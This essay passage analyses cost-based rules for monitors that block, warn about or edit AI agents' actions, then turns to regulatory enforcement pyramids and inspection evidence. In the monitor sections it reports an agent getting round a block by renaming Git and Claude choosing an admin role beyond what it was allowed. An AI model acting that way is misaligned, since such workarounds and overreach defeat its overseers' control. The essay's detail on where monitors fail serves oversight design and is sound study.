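In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule of this kind for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $c$, the system should decline whenever the probability of the positive class is between $c$ and $1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, it answers only when one class has a probability above 80%.

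Yao's theory of three-way decisions sorts cases into those to accept, those to reject and those to defer. As Yao explains in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, two thresholds separate the three groups, and the costs of the possible decisions determine the thresholds.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to declining to answer, as if the case went to someone who always knew the answer. An approval prompt would work this way if the person reading it never made a mistake. In practice, warnings prevent only some of the harm and edits can cause new harm, so the formulas above include $r$, $q$ and $D$.

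If the monitor can only allow or block, a single threshold remains:

$$p = \frac{B}{H+B}$$

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold for AI systems that accept or reject changes to code. With the values above, the threshold is about 1% for severe harm and 33% for mild harm, far below the 6.5% and 78% at which blocking beats editing. A monitor without milder responses therefore has to block much more often.

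### Reversible and irreversible harm

Much of the difference between severe and mild harm can come from whether anyone can undo the damage. Suppose that losing the branches for good would cost 1000, but a colleague has a copy. Restoring it costs 10 and works 99% of the time. The expected harm is then

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 1000 = 19.9$$

The copy moves the deletion from the severe column of the table to the mild one. Restoration fails one time in a hundred, and those failures account for half of the remaining expected cost, so it is worth checking that the copy exists and is recent.

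Reversibility also shapes the design of deployed agents. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex recommends letting the agent edit files without asking if the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Otherwise, it recommends read-only access. Even in a folder where the agent can write, the default sandbox protects Git's own records, which keeps the agent from damaging the history needed to undo its other edits.

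Anthropic built its 0–10 scale for grading harm in past sessions on a similar idea. A fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code, scores 10. Claude Code's monitor also receives the repository's current status before it judges a Git command that could discard unsaved work. The status shows whether the command would destroy any work.

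Irreversible harm also gives the monitor a reason to wait, which the four formulas leave out. If the monitor holds the deletion, the user can still delete the branches tomorrow, but nobody can undo a deletion that destroyed the only copy. Suppose the monitor can get a reliable answer from the user at a cost of 3. For severe harm, asking has a lower expected cost than all four responses whenever $p$ is between 0.5% and 70%. For mild harm, asking never has the lowest expected cost, because an edit always costs less than 3. Asking only helps if the answer is reliable, because a user who clicks "approve" out of habit delays the action without giving the monitor any information.

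A monitor can also wait too long to step in. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues studied this in *RESCUE* (2026), using simulated robots that pick up and place objects. They saved the state of each run at regular intervals, then restarted it from every saved point with different responses and counted how often the robot succeeded. They define the recoverability horizon as the last point at which at least one available response still has a high enough chance of success, usually at least 50%.

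Of 66 failed runs of one robot model, 14 had a point from which the robot could have recovered by carrying on. The number rose to 34 if the robot could also perform a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, released any object it held and backed away. With other models and tasks, the same routine made recovery less likely. Whether a harm is reversible therefore depends on the available responses as well as the situation. For example, deleted branches can be recovered from a colleague's copy, but only if someone asks for it before the colleague deletes it too.

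### What happens after a block or a warning

The formula for blocking assumes that the block prevents the harm, but an agent may reach the same result another way, as the Anthropic model did when it gave Git a new name. Let $g$ be the chance that a blocked agent does the same harm by another route. Blocking then costs $(1-p)B + pgH$, and it becomes cheaper than editing when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{B-D}{(1-q-g)H}$$

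For severe harm, a 5% chance that the agent works around a block raises the threshold for blocking from 6.5% to 12.3%. At a 10% chance, blocking leaves as much harm as editing does, and editing has a lower expected cost however likely the harm is. But agents may also work around edits, and $q$ should account for that.

Small changes in how agents react to a block can therefore change which response is best, so it makes sense to discourage workarounds directly. After a denial, OpenAI tells Codex not to work around the block, and Anthropic tells Claude Code the same. Trębacz and colleagues also look for cases where Codex tries to game the reviewer, but do not report how many they have found.

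The formula for warning has the opposite problem, because it assumes that harmless actions always go ahead. Suppose the recipient of a warning drops one harmless action in ten, and each dropped action costs as much as a mistaken block. This adds only about 1 to the cost of a warning, but it makes warning the wrong choice at every probability of harm, though only narrowly when the harm is severe. The monitor should then switch directly from allowing to editing, at a probability of 0.33% for severe harm and 14% for mild harm. A designer who measures only how many harmful actions a warning stops could easily miss this.

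### From an alarm to a probability

Many monitors raise an alarm without giving a probability, but we can estimate one from their error rates. If one action in a thousand is harmful, about one in six (17%) of the actions that Claude Code's monitor blocks are harmful. At that probability, under the rule, the monitor should block the action if the harm would be severe and only warn if it would be mild.

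The same reasoning shows how many false alarms a monitor can afford. Let $\pi$ be the share of all actions that are harmful and $d$ the share of those that the monitor detects. If the monitor blocks every action it flags, the blocks are worth their cost only if its false positive rate is below

$$f^* = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{dH}{B}$$

If one action in a thousand is harmful and the monitor detects 83% of harmful actions, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 8.3% for severe harm but only 0.17% for mild harm. Claude Code's measured rate of 0.4% falls between the two. Blocking on every alarm would therefore be a good policy when an action could delete the only copy of a branch, but a poor one when someone could restore the branch in minutes.

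Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived a similar limit for a monitor that stops a robot and makes it start again. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would cost more than it saved if it wrongly stopped more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor, which raised an alarm when the robot's arm had stopped making progress, was set to a false alarm rate of 5% and did worse than no monitor. The monitors they tested passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but none of the 15 that compared their cost with the cost of never intervening.

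The limit was so low partly because failures did little harm. A failed run only wasted time until it reached a fixed cut-off, so a correct alarm saved little time. If a failing robot could break something, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

An alarm may also carry almost no information. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%. Under stricter scoring, 100 of the 186 withheld answers were wrong, compared with about 130 expected from a random choice. For an alarm like this, $p$ is no higher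 after the alarm than before it, so the monitor has no reason to treat flagged actions differently.

### Whether the probability is accurate

A monitor that reports probabilities is well calibrated if they match how often harm occurs. For example, about 5% of the actions that it rates as 5% likely to cause harm should cause harm. Calibration matters a great deal for severe harm, where the thresholds for warning and editing are only half a percentage point apart.

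Kudum and colleagues tested whether language models keep their estimate of risk separate from the cost of a mistake. They gave four AI reviewers 720 proposed software changes, half of which failed their tests. Each reviewer reported the probability that a change would fail, then accepted or rejected it. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad change cost the same as rejecting a good one. In the other, it cost ten times as much, and the prompt gave the failure probability above which a change should be rejected, about 9%. The code and other evidence were the same in both versions, so the reported probabilities should have been the same too.

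On average, the reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. Most of this was noise, because the answers also changed when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. The new costs added only 2.0 to 6.8 points to that, and for one reviewer the extra movement could have been chance. Some of the movement clearly came from one reviewer repeating the threshold in the prompt, which it gave as its exact probability in 37 of the 80 cases where the other evidence suggested that a change was fine.

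Under the high-cost prompt, the reviewers' decisions lost an average of between 1.37 and 3.74 per pair of changes, whereas rejecting everything would have lost 1. Kudum and colleagues took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applied the high-cost threshold in ordinary code, which reduced the loss to between 1.00 and 1.13. They suggest asking the model only about risk and using code to account for the costs.

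That advice is sensible, but following it doesn't make the estimates good enough for a strict threshold. Even the improved system did no better than rejecting everything, and it accepted at most 2.25% of the changes. An agent under such a monitor would get almost nothing done. However, half of the changes in this test were bad, whereas nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless. Models may well also give steadier answers about obviously safe commands.

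*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule also no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities are only estimates, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A monitor could similarly have one threshold for deletions and another for uploads, and its designer could adjust each after seeing which decisions were wrong.

### Risk levels and absolute prohibitions

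The rule does not need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule only needs to know which side of a threshold the probability is on. A monitor can therefore sort actions into a few broad levels, as Codex's automatic reviewer does:

| Risk level | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Approves the action if the policy allows it |
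| High | Approves it only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it |
| Critical | Denies it |

The risk level is mainly a proxy for $H$, while authorisation affects $p$, because users are less likely to regret an action they clearly requested. The reviewer should therefore deny the branch deletion unless the user has named the shared branches.

The authorisation has to cover what the agent does. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Claude Code's monitor detected that this role went far beyond what the user had authorised.

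Codex also has a rule for when it has no estimate. If the reviewer crashes, times out or returns an answer that the software can't read, the action does not run, although Codex tells the agent that a timeout is no proof of danger. This rule treats every action whose review fails as though $H$ were large, which is reasonable here because routine work inside the sandbox never goes to the reviewer.

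Some actions are so dangerous that no estimate could justify allowing them. Anthropic's monitor is meant never to approve data exfiltration, which includes sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which hold even if a user in the organisation asks for the action.

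The expected-cost rule helps explain why a fixed prohibition makes sense. If a leak would cost 1,000,000 and a mistaken block costs 10, blocking has the lower expected cost once the chance of harm exceeds 0.001%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below that level, a tester would need to check about 300,000 similar actions and find none harmful. Anthropic's published test of false positives used 10,000 tool calls. Nobody can measure the probability of harm well enough to rely on it, so little is lost if the monitor ignores it.

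A prohibition also protects against mistakes about authorisation, which caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. But a language model still has to recognise exfiltration. Pushing code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one is a leak. Anthropic therefore has its software check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. A prohibition that covers too much also blocks useful work. One against deleting any shared branch would prevent the accident in the branch example, but would make the agent useless for cleaning up the repository.

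### A limit on false interventions over a whole run

A rule for single actions doesn't limit how often the monitor disrupts a long task. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 500 independent checks, a monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% per check. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead collects evidence throughout the run and intervenes only when the total is large enough.

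The method starts with simple conditions that software can check at each step, such as whether a tool call failed or whether the agent has repeated an earlier action. A learning algorithm then searches past runs for combinations of these conditions that are common in failed runs and less common in successful ones. For example, one combination might be that the agent repeats an action and the action fails again. The monitor's signal $X_i$ is 1 if any of the chosen combinations holds at step $i$, and 0 otherwise.

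The signal also fires during successful runs, so a single firing proves little. Let $\rho$ be a reference rate, chosen so that the signal fires less often than this in most successful runs. The monitor's evidence starts at 1, and after $t$ steps it is

$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_i}}{1-\rho+\rho e^{\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly each step counts. The evidence grows when the signal fires and shrinks when it does not. The monitor intervenes when $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where the designer chooses $\alpha$.

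The formula describes a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at every step that the signal will fire. The odds are fair if the signal fires at rate $\rho$. If the true rate is $\rho$ or lower, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$, however many times the monitor checks the total.

The full limit on false interventions is higher than $\alpha$, because the signal fires unusually often in some successful runs and the learned rules may not fit new runs perfectly. Chen and colleagues give an example in which these problems add 2 percentage points. Setting $\alpha$ to 1% then limits false interventions to 3% of successful runs, and setting it to 5% limits them to 7%. A higher $\alpha$ also lets the monitor catch more failures. The guarantee requires future runs to resemble past ones, so it may no longer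 hold if the developer changes the agent's model or gives the agent a new kind of task.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on 300 programming tasks with a small language model, using 180 runs for learning and 120 for testing. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 test runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, which saved 34.46% of the tokens. The agent solved 19 tasks instead of 22, but used about 24% fewer tokens per solved task. Whether the savings justify losing three solved tasks depends on how valuable a solved task is.

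The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1%, but their settings also allowed the signal to exceed its expected rate in 10% of successful runs, so the limit on mistaken stops was about 11% even under ideal conditions. The 3 mistaken stops are 13.64% of the 22 successful runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%, so the experiment can't show whether the limit held.

The method is also slow by design. With the experiment's values, each firing raises the evidence by about 6.5%, and each step without a firing cuts it by about 23%. Even if the signal fired at every step, the monitor would need 73 steps to reach its threshold of 100. This delay is acceptable when an agent is repeating itself and wasting tokens, but the agent in the branch example could delete the only copy of a colleague's work in its third step. A monitor that limits its interventions this way still needs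 to check each destructive action individually.

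## How regulators move from advice to sanctions

The expected-cost rule is used to choose a response to one action, and it takes the chance of harm as given. A regulator deals with the same firms for years, so it also has to consider how each response will affect what a firm does next. Its responses range from a quiet word with a manager to closing the business. Responsive regulation, an influential theory of how to move between them, holds that a regulator should fit its response to the firm's conduct, usually starting with persuasion and escalating if that fails.

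### Persuasion or punishment

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) tried to settle a long dispute about why firms obey the law. Most academics who studied regulation held that firms comply only when they fear tough sanctions, while most regulators held that gentle persuasion usually works. Many of the academics suspected that industry had captured the regulators, and the regulators often thought the academics had no idea how to get results.

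John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had spent years interviewing and observing managers in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and found support for both sides. Some nursing homes made expensive improvements at an inspector's request even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Managers told him they did so because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Other homes cared only about profit. Many fell in between. Some met a minimum standard of care and then made as much money as they could, while others covered their costs and then gave the best care they could afford. The same manager could also be caring in one meeting and calculating in the next.

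If firms vary this much, neither persuasion nor punishment can work alone. Calculating firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades, while one that mostly punishes will insult managers who were trying to comply and may lose their goodwill. Inspectors who prosecute every violation also spend their time in court instead of in mines. Firms respond to punishment by sharing methods of legal resistance and looking for loopholes, and the regulator then writes ever more detailed rules to close them.

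Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would comply with any rule and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the other 75% would probably comply, but only if the government could credibly threaten to punish the dishonest 5%. These figures are only one official's impression. If they are roughly right, punishing a few firms matters mainly because of its effect on whether the others comply.

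### The enforcement game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) explains why a firm in that middle group could comply even without goodwill, when it might get away with cheating. The model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A firm can comply with the purpose of a pollution rule or evade it. The agency can be flexible and overlook technical breaches that do little harm, or it can strictly enforce every rule. Each cell gives the firm's yearly cost and the pollution prevented.

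| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Two of the cells loosely follow real cases in California, and the other two are hypothetical. In one district, a firm changed its production process with the agency's tacit consent. The change cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, and it cost less. In another district, a firm fought the agency in court and then installed the smallest scrubber it legally could.

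In a single encounter, evading saves the firm $1 million whatever the agency does, and being strict prevents another 25 tons of pollution whatever the firm does. The firm therefore evades and the agency is strict. In this outcome, shown in the bottom right cell, the firm pays more and the agency prevents less pollution than if they had cooperated.

Repeated dealings can change the result if the agency plays "tit for tat". It starts out flexible, and in each later round it treats the firm as the firm treated it in the round before. Let $w$ be the weight the firm gives to costs in the next round compared with costs now. It is lower if the firm cares little about the future or doubts that there will be another round. In millions of dollars, the firm's total costs are

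$$\text{always comply: } 2 + 2w + 2w^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-w}$$

$$\text{always evade: } 1 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = 1 + \frac{3w}{1-w}$$

Complying is cheaper whenever $w$ is above 0.5. Scholz puts $w$ at about 0.8 for an average industrial corporation. At that value, complying costs $10 million in total and always evading costs $13 million. Alternating between the two costs about $11.7 million, so the firm can't gain by cheating every other round either.

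The same example shows why the agency has to forgive. Suppose the firm has just cheated and the agency has turned strict. If the firm goes back to complying, it pays $4 million once and $2 million in each later round, or $12 million in total. Continuing to evade would cost it $15 million, so it should comply. If the agency stayed strict forever, complying would cost $20 million, and the firm would do better to keep evading. A permanent blacklist may discourage a firm from cheating the first time, but it gives a firm already on the list no reason to reform.

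Tit for tat also depends on the agency finding out fairly quickly what the firm did. Scholz represents slow detection as longer rounds. If the agency needs two years instead of one, $w$ falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If it needs four years, $w$ falls to about 0.41, and the firm does better by cheating. The agency can also ruin cooperation by insisting on the scrubber after a firm has voluntarily changed its process, because the firm then pays twice and has little reason to volunteer again.

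Braithwaite had reached the same strategy as Scholz from nearly opposite assumptions. Scholz holds that forgiveness works because compliance then costs a firm less than evasion, while Braithwaite holds that people who get a second chance become more committed to obeying the law. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a policy supported by both accounts is more likely to be sound, since a regulator rarely knows which one fits a particular firm.

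### The levels of the enforcement pyramid

Tit for tat gives the regulator only two settings. Ayres and Braithwaite replace them with an enforcement pyramid, a ranked set of responses with frequent mild ones at the base and rare severe ones at the top. Their best-known example could apply to workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, while other fields, such as banking, would need different sanctions. From the base upwards, its levels are:

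| Level | What the regulator does | Why the firm might change |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Explains the problem and asks the firm to fix it | It wants to do the right thing |
| Warning letter | Puts the demand in writing | It sees that a penalty could follow |
| Civil penalty | Imposes a fine without a criminal charge | Evasion now costs money |
| Criminal prosecution | Takes the firm or its managers to court | It fears a conviction and the publicity |
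| Licence suspension | Closes the plant or business for a time | It loses income until it complies |
| Licence revocation | Ends the business permanently | It has no choice |

A willing firm should need only the first level. A calculating firm will hold out until the likely penalty exceeds what it gains by evading, so the middle levels matter most for such a firm. The levels up to suspension work largely through persuasion or deterrence, and deterrence works only on a firm that responds to penalties. Regulators told Braithwaite about owners who resented government instructions so much that they let the government close their nursing homes. Fines don't influence owners like these, so the top of the pyramid has to prevent violations whatever the owner wants.

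It is less clear how regulators should treat incompetent firms. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, matches them with licence revocation, on the grounds that they can't comply even if they want to. Ayres and Braithwaite would first try to persuade the managers to accept advice from consultants. Advice seems the better start if the firm can learn, because fining a nursing home doesn't teach its managers how to run it. Revocation makes more sense if the firm has had help and still can't comply, or if residents would suffer too much while it learned.

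The regulator makes the same first move with every firm, and the firms that ignore it show that they need a stronger response, so the regulator doesn't have to sort firms into these types in advance.

### Why regulators start at the base

Persuasion is cheap, so when it works the regulator can afford to visit more firms. Friendly inspectors who tried persuasion also often got tips from staff, while those who acted as tough law enforcers learned little. In mines and nursing homes, managers would take an inspector aside, point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on it. They had reason to talk because the regulator could punish somebody but was unlikely to punish those who helped.

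Ayres and Braithwaite also cite a review of more than 50 psychology studies, which found that when people experience rewards, surveillance or deadlines as controlling, they often lose motivation once the reward stops. A regulator can't watch every firm all the time, so it needs firms to comply when nobody is looking. But much of this research tested children and students, and companies may not react as they do.

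The threat of punishment can influence people even when no one mentions it. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an honest taxpayer, Smith, who has misread the law and claimed too large a deduction. Smith knows that the tax office can punish people. Smith will probably fight if the auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens a penalty, but is likely to apologise and pay if the auditor treats the error as a misunderstanding.

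### Why the top has to be credible

A firm that expects to comply eventually can still gain by stalling, because negotiating with the regulator postpones the expense and may win concessions. The pyramid removes this advantage if each refusal brings a heavier penalty or more frequent inspections.

But the regulator must be able to carry out its threats, and the harshest sanction is often the hardest to use. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes a regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. Using that power for an ordinary breach would be politically impossible, so the station can ignore the threat. Scott calls a pyramid with nothing between warnings and drastic sanctions a "broken pyramid". Ayres and Braithwaite criticize OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, for constantly imposing tiny fines with no serious sanction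 behind them, which annoyed cooperative firms without frightening the rest.

Ayres and Braithwaite also propose that a more severe top sanction lets a regulator rely more on persuasion. The idea came from a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group of agencies, which they call "benign big guns", had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks. The study couldn't measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it is weak evidence for the theory. Firms may have complied because they knew the agencies could use these powers, but some of the agencies may simply have been reluctant to act.

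Braithwaite's *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later narrowed the claim that persuasion works better when a regulator can escalate to harsher sanctions. Research on resistance to governments found that nonviolent movements were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones, but did worse when they had a violent wing. The capacity to escalate to violence therefore made persuasion less effective. Fining a company is very different from armed struggle, but the finding means the claim can't hold as a general law.

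### Moving back down

Once a firm starts to comply, the regulator should return to milder treatment, because a firm that faces the same strictness whether or not it complies has no incentive to change. The Australian Taxation Office built this into its own pyramid. Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) explains that tax officers consider how serious an offence is and whether the taxpayer admits fault and is prepared to make amends.

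Moving back from sanctions to advice is difficult in practice. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) points out that punishment can damage the relationship that persuasion depends on. A manager who has just been through a prosecution may not welcome informal advice from the inspector.

The political theorist Robert Goodin suggested a partial answer, which is to forgive between episodes but never forget. Australian nursing home inspections had this structure. A team visited, negotiated a report and an action plan, checked that the home carried out the plan, and then stayed away for a year or two. At the next inspection, the team could start with persuasion again while keeping the home's past behavior in mind. If the home had broken its last plan, the team might allow less time before moving to a warning.

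### Proportion to the harm and to the record

Regulators and courts in many countries also require a sanction to be proportionate. The usual test has three parts. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim as well. And its burden must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

Suppose a nursing home keeps a fire exit locked. Ordering the staff to take a record-keeping course would be unsuitable, because the door would stay locked. Closing the home would be suitable but unnecessary if the owner would obey an order to unlock the door. If the home's only fault were untidy records, closing it would be excessive, even if nothing else would make the owner tidy them.

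The pyramid fits the second part of the test well, because Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to escalate only as far as they must to secure compliance. It fits the third part less well. Baldwin and Black report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that the pyramid makes the sanction depend on the firm's cooperation rather than the seriousness of the breach.

Suppose one factory spills chemicals into a river, reports the spill at once and pays for the clean-up, while another refuses for months to put up a required safety notice. The first should face the heavier sanction if sanctions are in proportion to the harm, but the second should if they are in proportion to the party's record.

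Harm and record both matter because they provide different information. The harm indicates how much damage a repeat would do and what the victims can reasonably demand. The record indicates how likely a repeat is and how much pressure it would take to prevent one. A regulator can use the harm to set a range of acceptable sanctions and the record to choose within it. Ayres and Braithwaite accept part of this, since they want the law to limit how severe a sanction can be and which offences it can apply to. Such a cap would protect the second factory from closure, but the first could still receive only a warning, so the range also needs a minimum for serious harm.

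Two firms that commit the same breach may receive different sanctions because one was more cooperative, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the inspector was responding to that cooperation or was biased. Scott suggests that regulators publish their enforcement policies and decisions, which would at least let firms predict how regulators will treat them.

### The Hampton and Macrory reviews

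Britain wrote much of this into law. In 1998 the government introduced the Enforcement Concordat, a voluntary code whose signatories promised to help firms comply and to enforce the rules openly, consistently and proportionately. Two official reviews then developed these principles further.

The first, by the businessman Philip Hampton in 2005, was mostly about inspection. Hampton recommended that every regulator focus on the firms that posed the greatest risk, judged by how likely they were to break the rules and how much damage that would do. He also wanted some random inspections, because a regulator that visits only firms it already considers risky may never discover that it has misjudged the others.

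The second review, by the lawyer Richard Macrory in 2006, covered penalties. He found that in many areas regulators had no credible threat to back up their advice. They could usually prosecute, but courts often set fines too low to deter a calculating offender. Macrory proposed, among other principles, that a sanction should suit the offender and be proportionate to the offence and the harm.

The Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 then allowed ministers to give regulators civil sanctions such as fixed penalties, orders to stop an activity, and binding promises from the firm to put things right. These filled the gap between a warning and a prosecution. A statutory code also set out how regulators should approach enforcement. According to Scott, some critics think these reforms weaken enforcement by favouring mild measures even where a breach deserves a severe one.

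### Why the pyramid became popular

Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) attributes the book's success partly to its timing, since the pyramid appealed both to people who wanted less red tape and to those who wanted stricter enforcement.

*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) argues that practitioners liked the pyramid because it justified in theory the professional autonomy they already wanted. An inspector who decides when to persuade and when to punish has far more freedom than one who applies a fixed table of fines. Scholars, in Mascini's account, liked it as a practical way to improve regulation without political arguments about capitalism. If Mascini is right, the pyramid's popularity is poor evidence that it works. He also argues that focusing on the pyramid led people to neglect the questions of principle that mattered most to Ayres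 and Braithwaite.

Cooperation between regulators and firms develops most easily when the same inspectors deal with the same few firms for years, but so do bribery and cosy deals. Rotating the inspectors reduces corruption, but it also breaks up the relationships that make tit for tat work. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want a third party, such as a trade union in a workplace safety case, to watch the regulator. It would have the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to prosecute. Critics reply that such groups could become shadow regulators or bring negotiations to a standstill.

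### Where the pyramid fits badly

The enforcement game works only if the firm expects to meet the regulator again. In a one-off encounter $w$ is zero, and a firm that cares only about money will cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite concede this for cases such as a traveller who cheats customs in a foreign country. They reply that no state can afford to punish everyone, so it should reserve automatic punishment for the most serious offences and ask other offenders to put things right. Publicity can also substitute for repeated dealings, because a firm that has never met the regulator may have heard what happened to a competitor. That helps in a close-knit industry but not with travellers, who don't hear about each other's punishments.

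Baldwin and Black argue that when a breach could be catastrophic, the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. Braithwaite's position allows this. John Braithwaite's website describes the pyramid as a presumption in favour of trying the lower levels first, and the 1992 book states that none of its proposals is universally applicable. An imminent disaster is surely a good enough reason to override that presumption. However, the pyramid then offers less guidance, because the regulator must decide which harms are grave enough before it knows how the firm will respond. If even the first breach would be intolerable, no sanction afterwards will be enough, and the regulator needs a check beforehand, such as a licence that the firm must obtain before it starts.

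Regulators also find it hard to judge motives. Scholz notes that inspectors rely on clues such as the manager's attitude and the condition of the equipment, and many OSHA inspectors said that an apparently cooperative firm had fooled them at least once. This difficulty favours starting the same way with every firm, since the regulator doesn't have to judge motives first. But Baldwin and Black think it wasteful to start with advice for all offenders in a trade if the regulator already knows that most of them ignore it. Braithwaite later moved partway towards this view. He would still start with negotiation, but would have the regulator assess the firm's motives and abilities when deciding how to escalate. The regulator then has to judge motives after all, but it can take into account how the firm responded to its first approach.

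A regulator may have no intermediate sanctions, or no formal sanctions at all. Scott describes how British bodies such as the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office improvised by giving advice, sometimes issuing a warning, and then using the press to shame the organisations that ignored them. Shaming can work well on a public body that fears embarrassment. Baldwin and Black point out that small, itinerant operators have little reputation to lose, so regulators need other sanctions for them.

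Baldwin and Black's broadest objection is that the pyramid concentrates on one regulator's dealings with one firm. They studied enforcement in seven areas overseen by Defra, the UK environment department, and found several bodies sharing the same job. For example, three organisations enforced the rules on identifying cattle. Tit for tat depends on the firm understanding what the regulator will do next, and a farmer who hears different things from three bodies may not be able to predict that.

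They want regulators to respond to five things besides the firm's compliance:

- how the firm sees the rules and the regulator
- the institutions around the regulator, including courts, politicians and other agencies
- how different enforcement tools help or hinder one another
- how well the regulatory system itself is performing
- changes in any of these

Baldwin and Black acknowledge the concern that regulators may lack the time and money to follow this list. Their example of sea fishing shows why the fourth item matters. Boats cover huge areas and land their catch at many places, inspectors can check only a very small proportion of them, and the quota system relies heavily on skippers' reports of their own catches. In 2003 the National Audit Office concluded that nobody could determine how many breaches went undetected. A fisheries regulator could respond perfectly to every skipper it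 caught and still miss most of the illegal fishing. It also couldn't tell whether its warnings worked, because a skipper with no further recorded offences may have started to comply or just become better at hiding illegal catches.

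## What enforcement does to later compliance

The enforcement pyramid rests on the prediction that firms which ignore advice will comply once the regulator gets tougher, and that willing firms will keep complying if treated gently. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction on factories, chemical companies, students in a laboratory and Facebook commenters.

A sanction can deter the firm that receives it, which is called specific deterrence, and other firms that hear about it, which is called general deterrence. If a regulator fines a nursing home for locking its fire exit, the managers may keep it unlocked from then on because they know what a violation costs. The owners of other homes may hear about the fine and check their own exits. A regulator that can visit only a few firms a year badly needs general deterrence, but specific deterrence is easier to study.

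Even specific deterrence is hard to measure, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. A factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of inspection. Recorded violations can also fall because firms have learned to hide them, as in sea fishing. Workplace safety offers some of the more useful evidence, because researchers can count injuries as well as the violations inspectors find.

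### Workplace inspections with and without penalties

Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) narrowed 11,947 references to 43 studies in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*. *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*, a summary from Tompa's employer, the Institute for Work & Health, reports strong evidence both that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not.

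The penalty may not explain all of the difference between penalised workplaces and others. Inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, so the penalised workplaces also had more hazards to remove, and more room to improve, than workplaces where the inspector found nothing wrong.

The institute's president took the result as further confirmation that specific deterrence works much better than general deterrence. The result doesn't quite show that, because a firm that receives a visit but no penalty has also dealt with the regulator directly. A more relevant earlier review by the Institute for Work & Health found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of them does.

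"Strong" in that earlier review meant consistent findings from at least three high-quality studies. Other reviewers have been less convinced. In *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) rated the evidence as low to very low in quality and called the effect of fines and penalties uncertain. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed studies of OSHA inspections and found five with moderate causal evidence and none with strong causal evidence.

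The size of the effect is uncertain too. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than uninspected ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 43%, and the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The two newest studies alone gave a reduction of 11%.

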